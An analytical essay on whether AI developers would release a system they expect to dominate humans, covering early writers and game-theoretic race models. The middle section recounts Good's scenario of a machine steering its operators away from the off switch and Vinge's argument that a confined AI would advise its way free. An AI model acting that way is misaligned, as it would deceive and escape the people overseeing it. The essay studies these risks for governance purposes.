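# Would a developer release an AI it knew would surpass and dominate its creators? Restraint, rivals and timing

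## What the question asks and where it comes from

Whether a developer would release an AI system that it expected to surpass and dominate humans is a question in AI governance, the field that studies how companies and states steer AI development. The developer has a finished system, or will soon have one. It expects the system to be a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. It also expects the system to dominate humans, meaning that the AI would decide what happens in place of humans, who could not reverse this. The developer can release the system, hold it back, or wait for better evidence or a better moment.

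Surpassing humans is different from dominating them, though people often confuse the two. A system could be far cleverer than anyone alive and still leave decisions to humans. Domination also doesn't require hostility. In a handover, humans might pass decisions to a system one at a time because it decides better than they do, and discover late that they cannot take those decisions back.

### Early texts

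The worry is about as old as the electronic computer. In *Can digital computers think?*, a 1951 talk for BBC radio, Alan Turing argued that a large enough computer with the right program could behave like a brain. He said that if a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than people do. Even if people could keep it subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", they would still feel humbled as a species. He thought the danger would arrive within the next thousand years if it arrived at all, and called it "remote but not astronomically remote". He did not advise against trying to build a thinking machine, and ended by saying that the attempt would help people find out how they themselves think.

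He went further in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for the BBC discussion programme *The '51 Society*. He said that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that at some stage people should "expect the machines to take control", as quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early arguments on the forum LessWrong.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960), Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, a book on control in animals and machines, explained why even a careful operator might fail to switch off a machine in time. Machines act faster than people, he wrote, and a person must notice that something is wrong before stopping one. His example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns that he should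 have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also pointed to checkers programs that could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He compared their makers to a slaveholder who wants a slave both clever and obedient, and wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He warned that people who start something too fast and too final to interrupt had better be sure that they have given it the purpose they really want. He also called it naive to assume that the faster people rush to use new powers, the better.

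The slavery comparison is only an analogy, and a checkers program is far from mastery over humans. Wiener himself expected the brain to stay ahead of machines at some level for a long time. His point about time lags is stronger because it requires only that the machine be fast.

Irving John Good took nearly the opposite view of haste in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good was a statistician who had broken German codes alongside Turing during the war, and his paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". He meant a machine that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.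 The first such machine would be the last invention humans need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

That proviso is odd because humans would have to trust what the machine tells them about controlling it, and they have good grounds for that trust only if the machine is already docile. Good also cited an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and suggested a million times as much for the machine, while conceding that "the sign is uncertain". Since the machine could do harm on that scale instead of good, the size of the figure supports caution about as well as it supports speed.

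Good later changed his mind. *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, describes a biographical note that Good wrote in 1998, when the IEEE Computer Society gave him an award. In it Good suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should read "extinction", because international competition meant that people could not prevent the machines from taking over. These are a few lines in a playful note that nobody read aloud at the ceremony, so they offer little argument to examine. But they show his concern moving from the machine itself, the subject of his 1965 proviso, to competition between rivals.

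Others had worried about rivals long before. Cade, in a 1966 text that lukeprog quotes at length, described a dilemma for any nation that builds such a machine: restricting the data it receives makes its advice worse, but lifting the restrictions lets it effectively govern. Cade thought somebody was certain to build one, because a nation under superior machine leadership would quickly dominate the world. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist at MIT, similarly told Pamela McCorduck for her 1979 history of AI, *Machines Who Think*, that refusing to do the work would not solve the problem because someone else would do it anyway. He also doubted that any state could license computers once they became cheap.

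In 1970, Good called for an association to consider the implications of ultraintelligent machines, and he hoped for a thorough discussion of the safeguards by 1980. According to Cade's account of the incentives, the hard part was stopping people, which a discussion body could not have done.

### Four developers

People who argue about the release decision often have different developers in mind, and the answer depends heavily on which.

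A developer who is certain that its AI would dominate people, does not want that and has no rival in sight faces an almost trivial choice, since release would bring about the outcome it likes least. The novelist Samuel Butler drew the same conclusion for all machinery in 1863, writing that "Every machine of every sort should be destroyed" (quoted by lukeprog). But such certainty is hard to reach. Turing compared the programmer to someone who plants a seed without understanding germination, and Wiener expected that people might understand how a machine performs only long after it had finished its task. A real developer would probably have alarming test results and a staff that disagreed about them. The most direct evidence about this developer comes from company rules that name a level of danger at which work must stop, and from the histories of scientists who gave up work they had come to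 fear.

Most actual developers would be in the position of giving domination some probability, p. Suppose that holding the system back is worth nothing either way, a release that goes well is worth G, and domination costs L. Release then has the higher expected value when (1 − p)G is greater than pL, which comes to

p < G / (G + L).

The developer should release at any risk below 10% if domination is nine times as bad as success is good, but only below 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Two developers can therefore agree on p and still choose differently. A company keeps a good part of G, while L falls on everybody, so a company that counts only its own gains and losses will tolerate more risk than the public would. Surveys of AI researchers' and executives' own estimates of p are relevant to this case, as are models of how much risk a year of waiting would remove.

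A rival can change the developer's decision. Suppose the ratio is still nine to one, G is 1, and the developer puts its own risk at 20% and a more careless rival's at 30%. Its own release is then worth 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, so without a rival it would hold. The rival's release is worth 0.7 − 2.7 = −2. If the first release permanently settles the outcome, the developer does better by going first as soon as it thinks the rival more likely than not to release. It can sincerely wish that nobody would release and still do so itself. Outsiders will have trouble telling this developer from one that merely finds the rival a convenient excuse. Even certainty of domination would not guarantee restraint here, because the developer might prefer domination by its own system to domination by someone else's, which is roughly the choice that Cade expected nations to face. Evidence on this can be sought in game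 theory, simulation games and the history of arms races.

Another kind of developer thinks domination by a better mind is acceptable, or good. For this developer, L in the formula is zero or negative, so no value of p would prevent release. A test showing that the system would take over might even hasten it. Early writers came near this view without quite adopting it. Good wrote in 1970, in a passage that lukeprog reproduces, that a world of machines without consciousness would have a utility of zero, and that this was preferable to societies in which most people live in misery. The roboticist Hans Moravec, writing in 1988, granted that intelligent machines "threaten our existence" but saw very little choice but to build them, because a virus or an asteroid would come sooner or later and a bigger, more competent culture would cope better. In that passage he hoped to preserve a culture, and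 he did not say that humans had to carry it on. The only evidence about this kind of developer is testimony, including that of living people who favour succession by AI.

A company can easily contain all four of these people, and then the outcome depends on who gets to decide.

### How a system gets loose

In practice, release is a series of steps that extend a system's reach, and some are easier for the developer to reverse than others.

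| Step | What the system can reach | What the developer can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Training with access to tools | Whatever the training environment connects to: programs, files, sometimes the internet | It can stop the run and delete the model, but cannot reverse what the model did outside |
| Internal use | The company's staff, code and computers, and its research on the next model | It can withdraw the model; the work that the model contributed stays in place |
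| Limited access | A few vetted customers or testers | It can close their accounts |
| Public access | Anyone who signs up, through the developer's own servers | It can end the service, at a cost in revenue and in products that depend on it |
| Open weights (the model's parameters, free to download) | Anyone with suitable hardware | Nothing, since every copy stays where it is |

Limited access, public access and open weights all count as release, because each lets the system act on the world outside its developer. In a staged release, the developer moves through them in order, starting with a few vetted users and watching what happens. Publishing the weights of any system, even a harmless one, is irreversible. The other steps are reversible only if the people responsible for shutting the system off are still able and willing to do so.

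Good doubted both for a system capable of domination. His 1970 text, also in lukeprog's timeline, describes how a machine might deal with the off switch. The machine could recommend its own operators, advise paying them well, and select older men who did not fear for their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots and have its critics ridiculed. The early steps are all advice to people who already work with the machine, and none requires a customer or a public launch.

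The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued against confinement in 1993 by comparing it to being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. An hour for them would be about 114 years for you, and Vinge had little doubt that over the years you could come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set you free. Good's intelligence explosion could also happen entirely during internal use, with each model designing the next.

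These thought experiments assume a great deal. Vinge stipulated the speed ratio, and Good's scenario needs operators who keep following the machine's recommendations for years. A system only somewhat better than its makers might stay easy to switch off. But Cade's dilemma suggests why confinement could weaken even without a clever escape. An owner who restricts the machine loses much of what it was built to provide, and so has a reason to loosen the restrictions. A developer that withholds a system from the public but uses it heavily inside the company may therefore still come to be dominated by it.

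### The kinds of evidence

As far as anyone knows, no developer has fully faced this decision, with a finished system that it firmly believed would dominate humans. All the evidence is therefore indirect.

Researchers can use formal models to work out exactly what a developer with certain beliefs and payoffs would do, but not whether real developers have those beliefs or payoffs. Small changes in the assumptions can also reverse the result, as the sums above suggest. With experiments and simulation games, researchers can see whether a rival or a deadline makes real people hastier when they face a shared risk. But the players stand to lose only some money or a game, so researchers have to guess how they would act with everything at stake.

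Case histories of earlier technologies involve real stakes and real governments. But they are a biased sample, because historians can only write them if the world survived the risks it took. They also can't show how developers would respond to a technology that could advise them on its own release, as an AI could.

The record of AI developers, including the models they held back in 2026, is the closest comparison because these companies would face the choice themselves, with their actual competitors and investors. It is good evidence of how they treat moderate dangers when caution costs them money. It is much weaker evidence of how they would treat an AI they expected to dominate them, because no developer has publicly said it expected that from a model it was holding back.

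Testimony and surveys are the most direct way to learn what developers believe, and almost the only way to learn whether any of them would welcome domination by AI. But statements are easy to make, and executives know that investors and regulators are listening. Company policies and laws are harder to adopt than a statement in an interview is to make, and outsiders can check conduct against them. How much we can learn from them about the decision to release depends on whether anyone other than the developer can enforce them, since a company can rewrite its own policy before it has to follow it.

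## Theory: why competitors may release a system they think dangerous

The earlier calculation, with risks of 20% and 30%, showed how a rival can push a developer to release a system it would otherwise withhold, but it treated the rival as a fixed threat. In practice, the rival is making the same kind of calculation, and each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

Game theorists have modelled this problem for AI since at least 2013, with results that look contradictory. In some models, even the prospect of an enormous catastrophe deters nobody from releasing, while in others two selfish rivals can both hold back indefinitely. The payoffs are fairly similar across these models, and most of the difference comes from what a developer assumes its rival will do.

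### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the other teams took.

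A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If another team's AI succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to the real position of AI researchers, who know what staff and money they have but not how hard the problem is. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But with n teams, this team would have won one race in n anyway, and in those races it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. The gain and the loss balance at

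s = µ / (en)

and if µ is at least en, every team takes full precautions. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. Teams are more careful when capability counts for a lot (high µ), and less careful when there are more of them or they dislike each other more.

Giving the teams more information usually makes things worse. With µ at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

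| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability will be careful if it is strong and take risks if it is weak. When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's level of safety depends on the capability gap ∆ between the top two teams. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up has to drop its own safety to s − ∆, so winning is worth s − ∆ to it, while staying second is worth s(1 − e). The leader therefore keeps its place if its safety is no higher than ∆/e. The race is most dangerous when the top teams are close and everybody knows it. With e = 1 and a gap of 0.1, the leader's safety is 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. With a gap of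 1 or more, the leader can be completely safe and still keep its place.

In some cases, more information or more teams can lower the risk. If capability counts for little and enmity is mild, teams that know every team's capability are safer than teams that know only their own. If capability counts for a lot and each team knows only its own, adding teams can make the race safer, because a weak team that skimps on safety is then less likely to win. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1%.

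Armstrong and colleagues suggest that developers build trust, agree on common aims or merge into joint projects. They also suggest that teams keep their capabilities secret in some conditions, though they admit that secrecy makes agreements harder to reach.

These results are hard to apply to a developer that expects its AI to dominate humans. In this model, some team always builds the AI, so the teams cannot all choose not to. Since e never exceeds 1 and a disaster is worth 0, a bitter enemy loses no more from a disaster than from defeat. A developer that thinks human extinction is far worse than coming second does not fit the model.

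### How the cost of catastrophe cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do all human cognitive tasks. Tan includes a separate penalty for catastrophe and finds that it makes no difference to the race, however large it is. In the two-player model, the leader releases first and the follower doesn't release at all.

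Let p be the chance that the released system ruins everyone, and D the cost of that ruin to each player. If the system is safe, it is worth V, and the follower gets a share f of this. Tan expects f to be close to zero, because he thinks that the winner would dominate the loser in every field. The leader also pays a cost I to release. The payoffs are then

leader: (1 − p)(1 − f)V − pD − I

follower: (1 − p)fV − pD

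Both lines contain −pD, because ruin hits the follower just as hard as the leader. When a player compares leading with following, that term cancels, and leading is better if

V > I / [(1 − p)(1 − 2f)].

Tan calls this value of V the preemption threshold. It doesn't depend on D, so a player choosing between leading and following would make the same choice whether ruin meant a recession or extinction.

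A player could also ask whether leading is worth anything at all, counting the risk of ruin. The leader's payoff is positive only if

V > (I + pD) / [(1 − p)(1 − f)],

which Tan calls the survival threshold, and this one does rise with D. If V lies between the two thresholds, the player releases even though it expects to lose by releasing, because it expects to lose more by following. This range is Tan's "suicide region".

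If f = 0, I = 10, p = 10% and D = 1,000, the preemption threshold is about 11 and the survival threshold about 122. A system worth 100 falls between them. The leader expects 90 − 100 − 10 = −20 and the follower expects −100, so each player would rather lead. Raising D to 10,000 leaves the lower threshold at about 11 but raises the upper one to about 1,122, so a worse catastrophe widens the range of system values at which players release at an expected loss.

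The proofs in Tan's draft contain errors, though the main result still holds. His printed condition for the region to exist doesn't follow from his thresholds. The correct condition is that pD is greater than fI/(1 − 2f), so with f = 0 any positive D is enough. He also writes the width of the region as the lower threshold minus the upper one, which shrinks as D grows, when he means the upper minus the lower. Although he sets the model in continuous time, with a value that fluctuates at random, he derives the thresholds from a single comparison at the moment of release. He leaves the best time to release for later work.

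The preemption threshold depends on p but not on D, which cancels. With the same numbers, the threshold is about 11 when the risk of ruin is 10%, 20 when it is 50%, and 100 when it is 90%. When ruin is certain, no value of V is high enough, because the leader would pay I and suffer the same disaster as the follower, who doesn't pay it. So even in the most pessimistic of these models, a developer that is sure its system will ruin everyone has no selfish reason to release it first.

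This also bears on Tan's claim that "warning shots", disasters that fall short of extinction, won't slow the race. He reasons that the players would learn only that D is larger. They would probably learn that p is larger too, but raising p from 10% to 50% only moves the threshold from 11 to 20, a small change relative to a prize worth hundreds. His prediction therefore holds up unless people conclude from the warning that ruin is close to certain.

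### Making the leader pay, or the winner share

Since release in Tan's model depends on the difference between leading and following, he looks for ways to narrow it.

His proposal for private liability puts a charge K on a leader whose system turns out to be unsafe, on top of the D that everyone suffers. The follower doesn't pay it, so it doesn't cancel. With f = 0, the preemption threshold becomes

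(I + pK) / (1 − p).

In the example above, K = 1,000 (equal to D) raises the threshold from 11 to 122, which is the survival threshold, so the suicide region disappears. K = 2,000 (twice D) raises it to 233, the value at which release becomes worthwhile for the two players taken together, since each loses D if things go wrong. By Tan's own definition, K = D is enough to close the suicide region, although he says it takes 2D. The higher value meets the stricter standard of what is good for both players together. Even that standard covers only the two players, which suits two states that speak for their populations better than two companies, whose release would put billions of other people at risk.

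Tan concedes that nobody could pay a sum like D, and after an extinction nobody would be left to collect it. He therefore wants the developer to deposit the money before release, with an independent custodian or through a catastrophe bond, and to lose it for releasing the system without an independent safety certificate, whether or not harm follows. But in his formula the developer loses the deposit, K, only when the system is unsafe, so the expected loss is pK. If the developer always lost the deposit for an uncertified release, the expected loss would be K, and a much smaller deposit would work. In the example, 100 would close the suicide region and 200 would meet the stricter standard, instead of 1,000 and 2,000. That makes the remedy more practical than Tan's figures suggest, at least where p is small.

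The enforcer has to be able to impose the deposit requirement on both developers. If only one has to post a deposit, the other can still take the lead without risking any money. Tan also admits that a developer expecting total dominance may think it worth losing the deposit.

Prize-sharing works by raising f. Tan's model for it is the windfall clause, a promise made in advance to distribute extraordinary profits from AI. Release stops being premature, for the leader alone and for both players together, once the follower's share reaches

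f = pD / (I + 2pD).

The same share satisfies both standards because leader and follower have equal payoffs at the preemption threshold, so their sum is zero exactly when each payoff is zero. In the example, f is about 48%. As the expected cost of ruin grows relative to I, f approaches one half, so for a serious catastrophe the winner has to promise nearly half of everything. At one half, the threshold is infinite because leading brings no gain.

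A promise to share the prize is hard to believe. If the winner would dominate every other player, as Tan assumes when he sets f near zero, nobody could force it to keep the promise. Prize-sharing looks more realistic if AI gives the winner a large but not overwhelming advantage, or if the rivals own stakes in each other's projects from the start.

Tan adds that monitoring can help while the rivals are still far from finishing a system. A leader that sees its rival is years behind may ignore the preemption threshold and wait until release is worthwhile in itself. Near the end, monitoring can backfire, because a laggard that learns the leader is about to finish may rush out an unsafe system in self-defence. Armstrong and colleagues found the same danger when everyone can see that the race is close.

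### When the rival might hold back

Tan contrasts his model of an AI race with nuclear deterrence. A state that doesn't strike first survives as long as its enemy doesn't strike either, so it still weighs the harm of nuclear war when deciding whether to strike. He argues that a developer gets no such safety from withholding its system, because it would suffer from its rival's failure anyway.

That is true if the rival releases. But if neither developer releases, nobody suffers ruin, just as with the missiles. Comparing leading with following leaves out this possibility, because in that comparison somebody always leads, yet it matters a great deal to a developer deciding whether to hold back.

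A small worked example puts it back. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from any data. Suppose that a developer can release now and be first, or hold. If it holds, the rival releases with probability q, and otherwise nobody does. Both systems have the same chance p of causing ruin, which costs D. The prize for a safe first release is W, and S is the value to the developer if nobody releases. L now stands for what the developer gets if the rival releases a safe system (the earlier formula used L for the cost of domination, which is part of D here). Then

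releasing is worth (1 − p)W − pD

holding is worth q[(1 − p)L − pD] + (1 − q)S

and releasing is better when

(1 − p)(W − qL) > (1 − q)(pD + S).

If the rival is certain to release, q is 1 and the right-hand side is zero, so D drops out, as in Tan's model, and so does S. For any lower q, D remains, multiplied by the chance that holding back would prevent a release.

With W = 100, L = 0, S = 20 and D = 1,000, the developer should release if it thinks the rival is more likely to release than this:

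| Chance of ruin (p) | Break-even chance that the rival releases (q) |
|---|---|
| 5% | None: releasing pays even without a rival |
| 10% | 0.25 |
| 25% | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.90 |
| 90% | 0.99 |
| 100% | 1, and even then releasing gains nothing |

A developer that sees a 10% risk of catastrophe needs only a modest suspicion that its rival will release to go first, while one that sees a 50% risk has to be about 90% sure. The threshold also rises with the size of the catastrophe, D. At a 10% risk, raising D from 1,000 to 10,000 moves the break-even q from 0.25 to 0.91.

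If ruin is certain, releasing is worth −D. Holding is also worth −D if the rival is certain to release, and worth more if the rival might not. A self-interested developer that is certain of ruin therefore gains nothing by being first. To release, it would have to prefer domination by its own system to domination by the rival's, not regard domination as a loss, or be mistaken about its own interests.

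The result also depends on how bad losing is. If the runner-up does reasonably well, so that L is 50 instead of 0, the break-even q at a 10% risk rises from 0.25 to 0.40. If L equals W, the limiting case of prize-sharing, q cancels from the condition and the developer decides as it would without a rival. But if the developer thinks defeat is as bad as ruin, so that L is −1,000, the break-even q falls to about 0.03. People who describe a rival's victory as the end of their country's freedom are in effect using a value like that, so they would release on very slight evidence about the rival.

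The rival can make the same calculation, so q depends on what the rival expects the first developer to do. At a 10% risk, two developers will both release if each gives the other a 50% chance of releasing, and both hold back if each gives the other a 10% chance. Either outcome will seem to confirm the expectations that led to it. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or a trust dilemma, in which each player prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races.

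At risks between about 3% and 7%, these payoffs produce a prisoner's dilemma instead: each developer does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. At a 5% risk, a developer that releases while its rival holds expects 95 − 50 = 45, compared with 20 if nobody releases. If both rush and each has an even chance of being first, each expects 47.5 − 50 = −2.5. Below about 3% there is no dilemma, because both would rather race than have nobody release. At a 1% risk, for example, each expects 49.5 − 10 = 39.5 from a race. So the popular idea that an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma is correct only for developers who think the risk is small but not negligible. That excludes the developers who would have to justify releasing a system they feared, because they think the risk is large.

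### When one system is more dangerous

The example gave both systems the same risk. If the developer's own system has a risk p₁ and the rival's a risk p₂, D doesn't fully cancel even when the rival is certain to release. With L = 0 and q = 1, releasing is better when

(1 − p₁)W > (p₁ − p₂)D.

If the rival's system is riskier, the right-hand side is negative and the developer always releases first, because the possible catastrophe is now a reason to release. With a 10% risk for the developer's system, a 30% risk for the rival's and the earlier payoffs, the break-even q drops from 0.25 to about 0.09. The developer has a reason to hold back if its own system is riskier. Against a rival whose system carries a 10% risk, a developer whose own risk is above about 18% does better to let the rival win, even if the rival is certain to release.

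Tan calls the extra motive to go first the "saviour premium". In his model it is D(p₂ − p₁), where D is the loss from a catastrophe and p₁ and p₂ are the risks of one if the developer or the rival releases. The premium can be large even when the two risks are close. With a release cost of 10, a D of 1,000, and risks of 10% for the developer and 12% for the rival, the premium is 20, which is more than the cost of release. The developer would then release a system with no economic value just to prevent the rival's release. So the people most worried about catastrophe can have the strongest reason to hurry, if they also believe they are slightly more careful than their competitors.

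Two percentage points is a tiny difference to detect in a risk that nobody knows how to measure. Both developers may sincerely believe they are the safer one, in which case at least one of them is wrong. With more developers, there are more chances for such an error.

Releasing first may not stop the rival from releasing too. Tan's race ends with the first release, which fits a system powerful enough to prevent all others. If both systems are released and either can cause ruin, two independent risks of 10% combine to 19%. A developer that joins a race it can't stop then adds to the danger, so D is again a reason to hold back.

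### Models in which restraint is stable

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects safety. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. That country gets A, the other gets a smaller amount B, and both lose c if either has accelerated. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of developing AGI. A country that stays at baseline while the other accelerates has a lower chance, x.

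If the other country stays at baseline, accelerating gains

(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c.

If A is 100, B is 0 and x is 20%, accelerating while the other holds back raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 80%, which is worth 30. If c is below 30, both countries accelerate whatever the other does, and they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is above 30, neither wants to be the first to break mutual restraint. Tan presents his result as a contrast with this model, but the two give the same outcome once a rival races. If the other country is already accelerating, both pay c in any case, so the shared cost again cancels and joining in gains (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is always positive.

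Restraint can last longer if the countries meet repeatedly. In an extended version, AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and both countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. They can agree to stay at baseline and to accelerate forever if either breaks the agreement. Suppose that c is 20, which would be too small to prevent a race in a single round, and that each country earns 10 per round when both stay at baseline and 8 when both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns 12. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, keeping the agreement is worth 140 and breaking it about 109. If the chance is 80%, keeping it is worth 52.5 and breaking it 56.8, so the agreement collapses because there may be no later rounds in which to punish a breach.

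Abraham and colleagues assume that the chance of AGI arriving stays constant. If it instead rises as developers get closer to AGI, as seems likely, restraint is easiest to maintain early and hardest when a developer's system is nearly ready.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reason for racing to superintelligence is also a reason not to race. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, rival states would see the project as a threat to their existence and might attack it before it was finished. If they could spy on it successfully, they might not need to attack, but they would keep up. A system strong enough to defeat great powers would also be extremely dangerous if its owner lost control of it, and the few people who did control it could overturn the government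 they were supposed to protect. In the terms used above, W is smaller and D is larger than supporters of a race think.

They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, and illustrate it with payoffs of 10 each if both states show restraint, 1 each if both race, and 2 for a lone racer and 0 for the other state. With those numbers, a state should show restraint if it thinks the chance of the other doing so is more than one in nine. Their claim that verification can be far from perfect relies on this low threshold, but they chose the numbers to illustrate the dilemma's structure. If a lone racer got 9 instead of 2, mutual restraint would still be stable, but each state would need to be more than 50% sure that the other would show restraint.

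Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which restraint fails. The United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that if it doesn't build, there is a 20% chance that China will. It regards losing control and falling under Chinese dominance as equally bad, so it builds. If the chance of China building fell below 10%, the United States would decide not to build, even if everyone still thought superintelligence was just as dangerous. Katzke and Futerman propose using verification to lower that chance. They think verification is feasible because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres that other states could see, and would be fairly easy to tell apart from civilian AI.

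*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, makes a related argument with simpler payoffs. If the value of a world without superintelligence is set at zero, a mutual pause is stable when the risk of ruin is greater than W/(W + D). The same threshold applies to a developer with no rival. When D is nine times W, as before, the threshold is 10%. That is far below the "well north of 50%" that Hunter Ash, a supporter of racing quoted in the post, thinks deterrence would need.

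According to the post, this threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race. That is correct, but only because the calculation asks whether a player would break a pause that the other is certain to keep. A player that can't be certain has to consider how bad losing would be, and the worked example showed how much that can matter. Ash worries about this uncertainty. He points out that a state can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas on the safety advocates' own view building AGI is the same as using it, so a player that is cheated cannot retaliate. The post's answer is that verification is the hard part, which does not resolve the disagreement about q.

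Restraint may even be the better choice against a rival that races. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they race and win, or pause to make safety complete. A state that pauses can still win, but with a lower probability. A safe win is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth −C, and a safe defeat is worth 0 if the winner takes all.

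Suppose two equally capable states see the race as winner-take-all, and there is little uncertainty about who would win. According to the formulas, if C, the harm of extinction relative to the benefit of winning, is above about 1.6, a mutual pause is stable because neither state wants to break it. If C is above about 8.9, a state does better to pause even if the other is racing. A state that pauses alone still wins about 18% of the time, and each such win replaces a dangerous system with a safe one, so the overall risk of catastrophe falls from 15% to about 12%. Above the second threshold, that reduction is worth the lower chance of winning.

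Doubling the uncertainty lowers the two turning points to about 0.8 and 2.2, and a smaller prize for the winner also lowers them. In the model, when one state is well ahead, the frontrunner may pause while the laggard races to catch up, so a responsible leader's restraint can give a less careful developer its best chance of winning. With a lead that would give the frontrunner an 88% chance of winning at equal speed, this pattern of pausing and racing occurs for values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6.

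The conclusion that a state does better by pausing when its rival races depends on the pausing state still being able to finish first with a perfectly safe system. A developer that can only release a dangerous system or keep it locked up doesn't have that possibility. The paper is an unreviewed preprint, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad agreement that it can be done safely. That is a reason to check the algebra, and the threshold formulas do follow from the stated payoffs.

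*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that conditions for cooperation may appear once a model includes existential risks that accumulate.

Tan differs from the others mostly in assuming that the rival is already committed to racing. His game begins with the race under way, so he treats the opponent's acceleration as the default. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, Katzke and Futerman, and the LessWrong post all begin with players that could still both hold back. If a rival were certain to race, restraint would collapse in their models. If Tan's follower had some chance of a world where nobody releases, D would return to his thresholds. Roussel and colleagues add a separate assumption, that a careful player might still win and make the world safer by doing so.

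A developer with a finished system resembles Tan's players more than one that has yet to start. It has little time left for repeated dealings with rivals, which may also be close to finishing. But Tan assumes certainty about the rival, and the developer can check that assumption. If its nearest competitor is a year behind, q may be close to zero for the next few months, and the danger of its own system counts in full over that period. If the rival did catch up, the developer could still release out of fear of the rival then.

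## Theory: how the most optimistic developer decides for all

A developer with no rival to fear might also release a dangerous system because it misjudges the danger. Suppose several developers have similar systems, none minds who goes first, and each will release only if it thinks the world would be better off. If release would do harm, most may see this and hold back, but the harm will still occur if even one wrongly expects a benefit and releases its system.

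When each member of a group can act alone, the one who most overrates the act decides for all, so the act happens too often. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder often overestimates what the item is worth. Unlike bidders, who each want a bargain for themselves, everyone in this model wants only the common good.

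That makes the problem different from a race. In Tan's model, the leader may know exactly how dangerous its system is and still release it, because it expects its rival to release one otherwise. Under the unilateralist's curse, no developer releases a system that it thinks is harmful. Ending the rivalry between developers would therefore not end the curse if they still judged and acted separately.

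### The arithmetic

In the model, release has a true value V, which is negative if release does more harm than good. No developer knows V. Each estimates it with a normally distributed error (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and releases if its estimate is above 0.

Suppose that V is −1, so that the harm is about the size of a typical error. A developer then releases only if its error is above 1, which has a probability of about 16%. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of N developers releases is

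1 − 0.841^N

| Developers | Chance that at least one releases |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

Each developer is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. The group still errs toward release because any one developer can release the AI, so the outcome depends only on the highest estimate. If three of the five developers had to agree, the chance of a harmful release would fall from 58% to about 3%.

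The chance of release depends heavily on how large the harm is compared with the errors in developers' estimates. With five developers, it is 11% if V is −2 and under 1% if V is −3, so the curse nearly disappears when the danger is plain to everybody. The curse explains how a system that would dominate humans could get out even if most of the developers able to release it had understood the danger, but it can't explain why a developer would release such a system while knowing what it would do and not wanting that to happen.

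But errors about superintelligence are probably large. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, points out that extreme disasters leave little data, so people have to rely on models and reach very different conclusions.

### What would lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which says that people acting for the common good should become less likely to act alone, by just enough that the group no longer acts too often. They describe three ways to follow it, but all three are awkward for companies that keep secrets.

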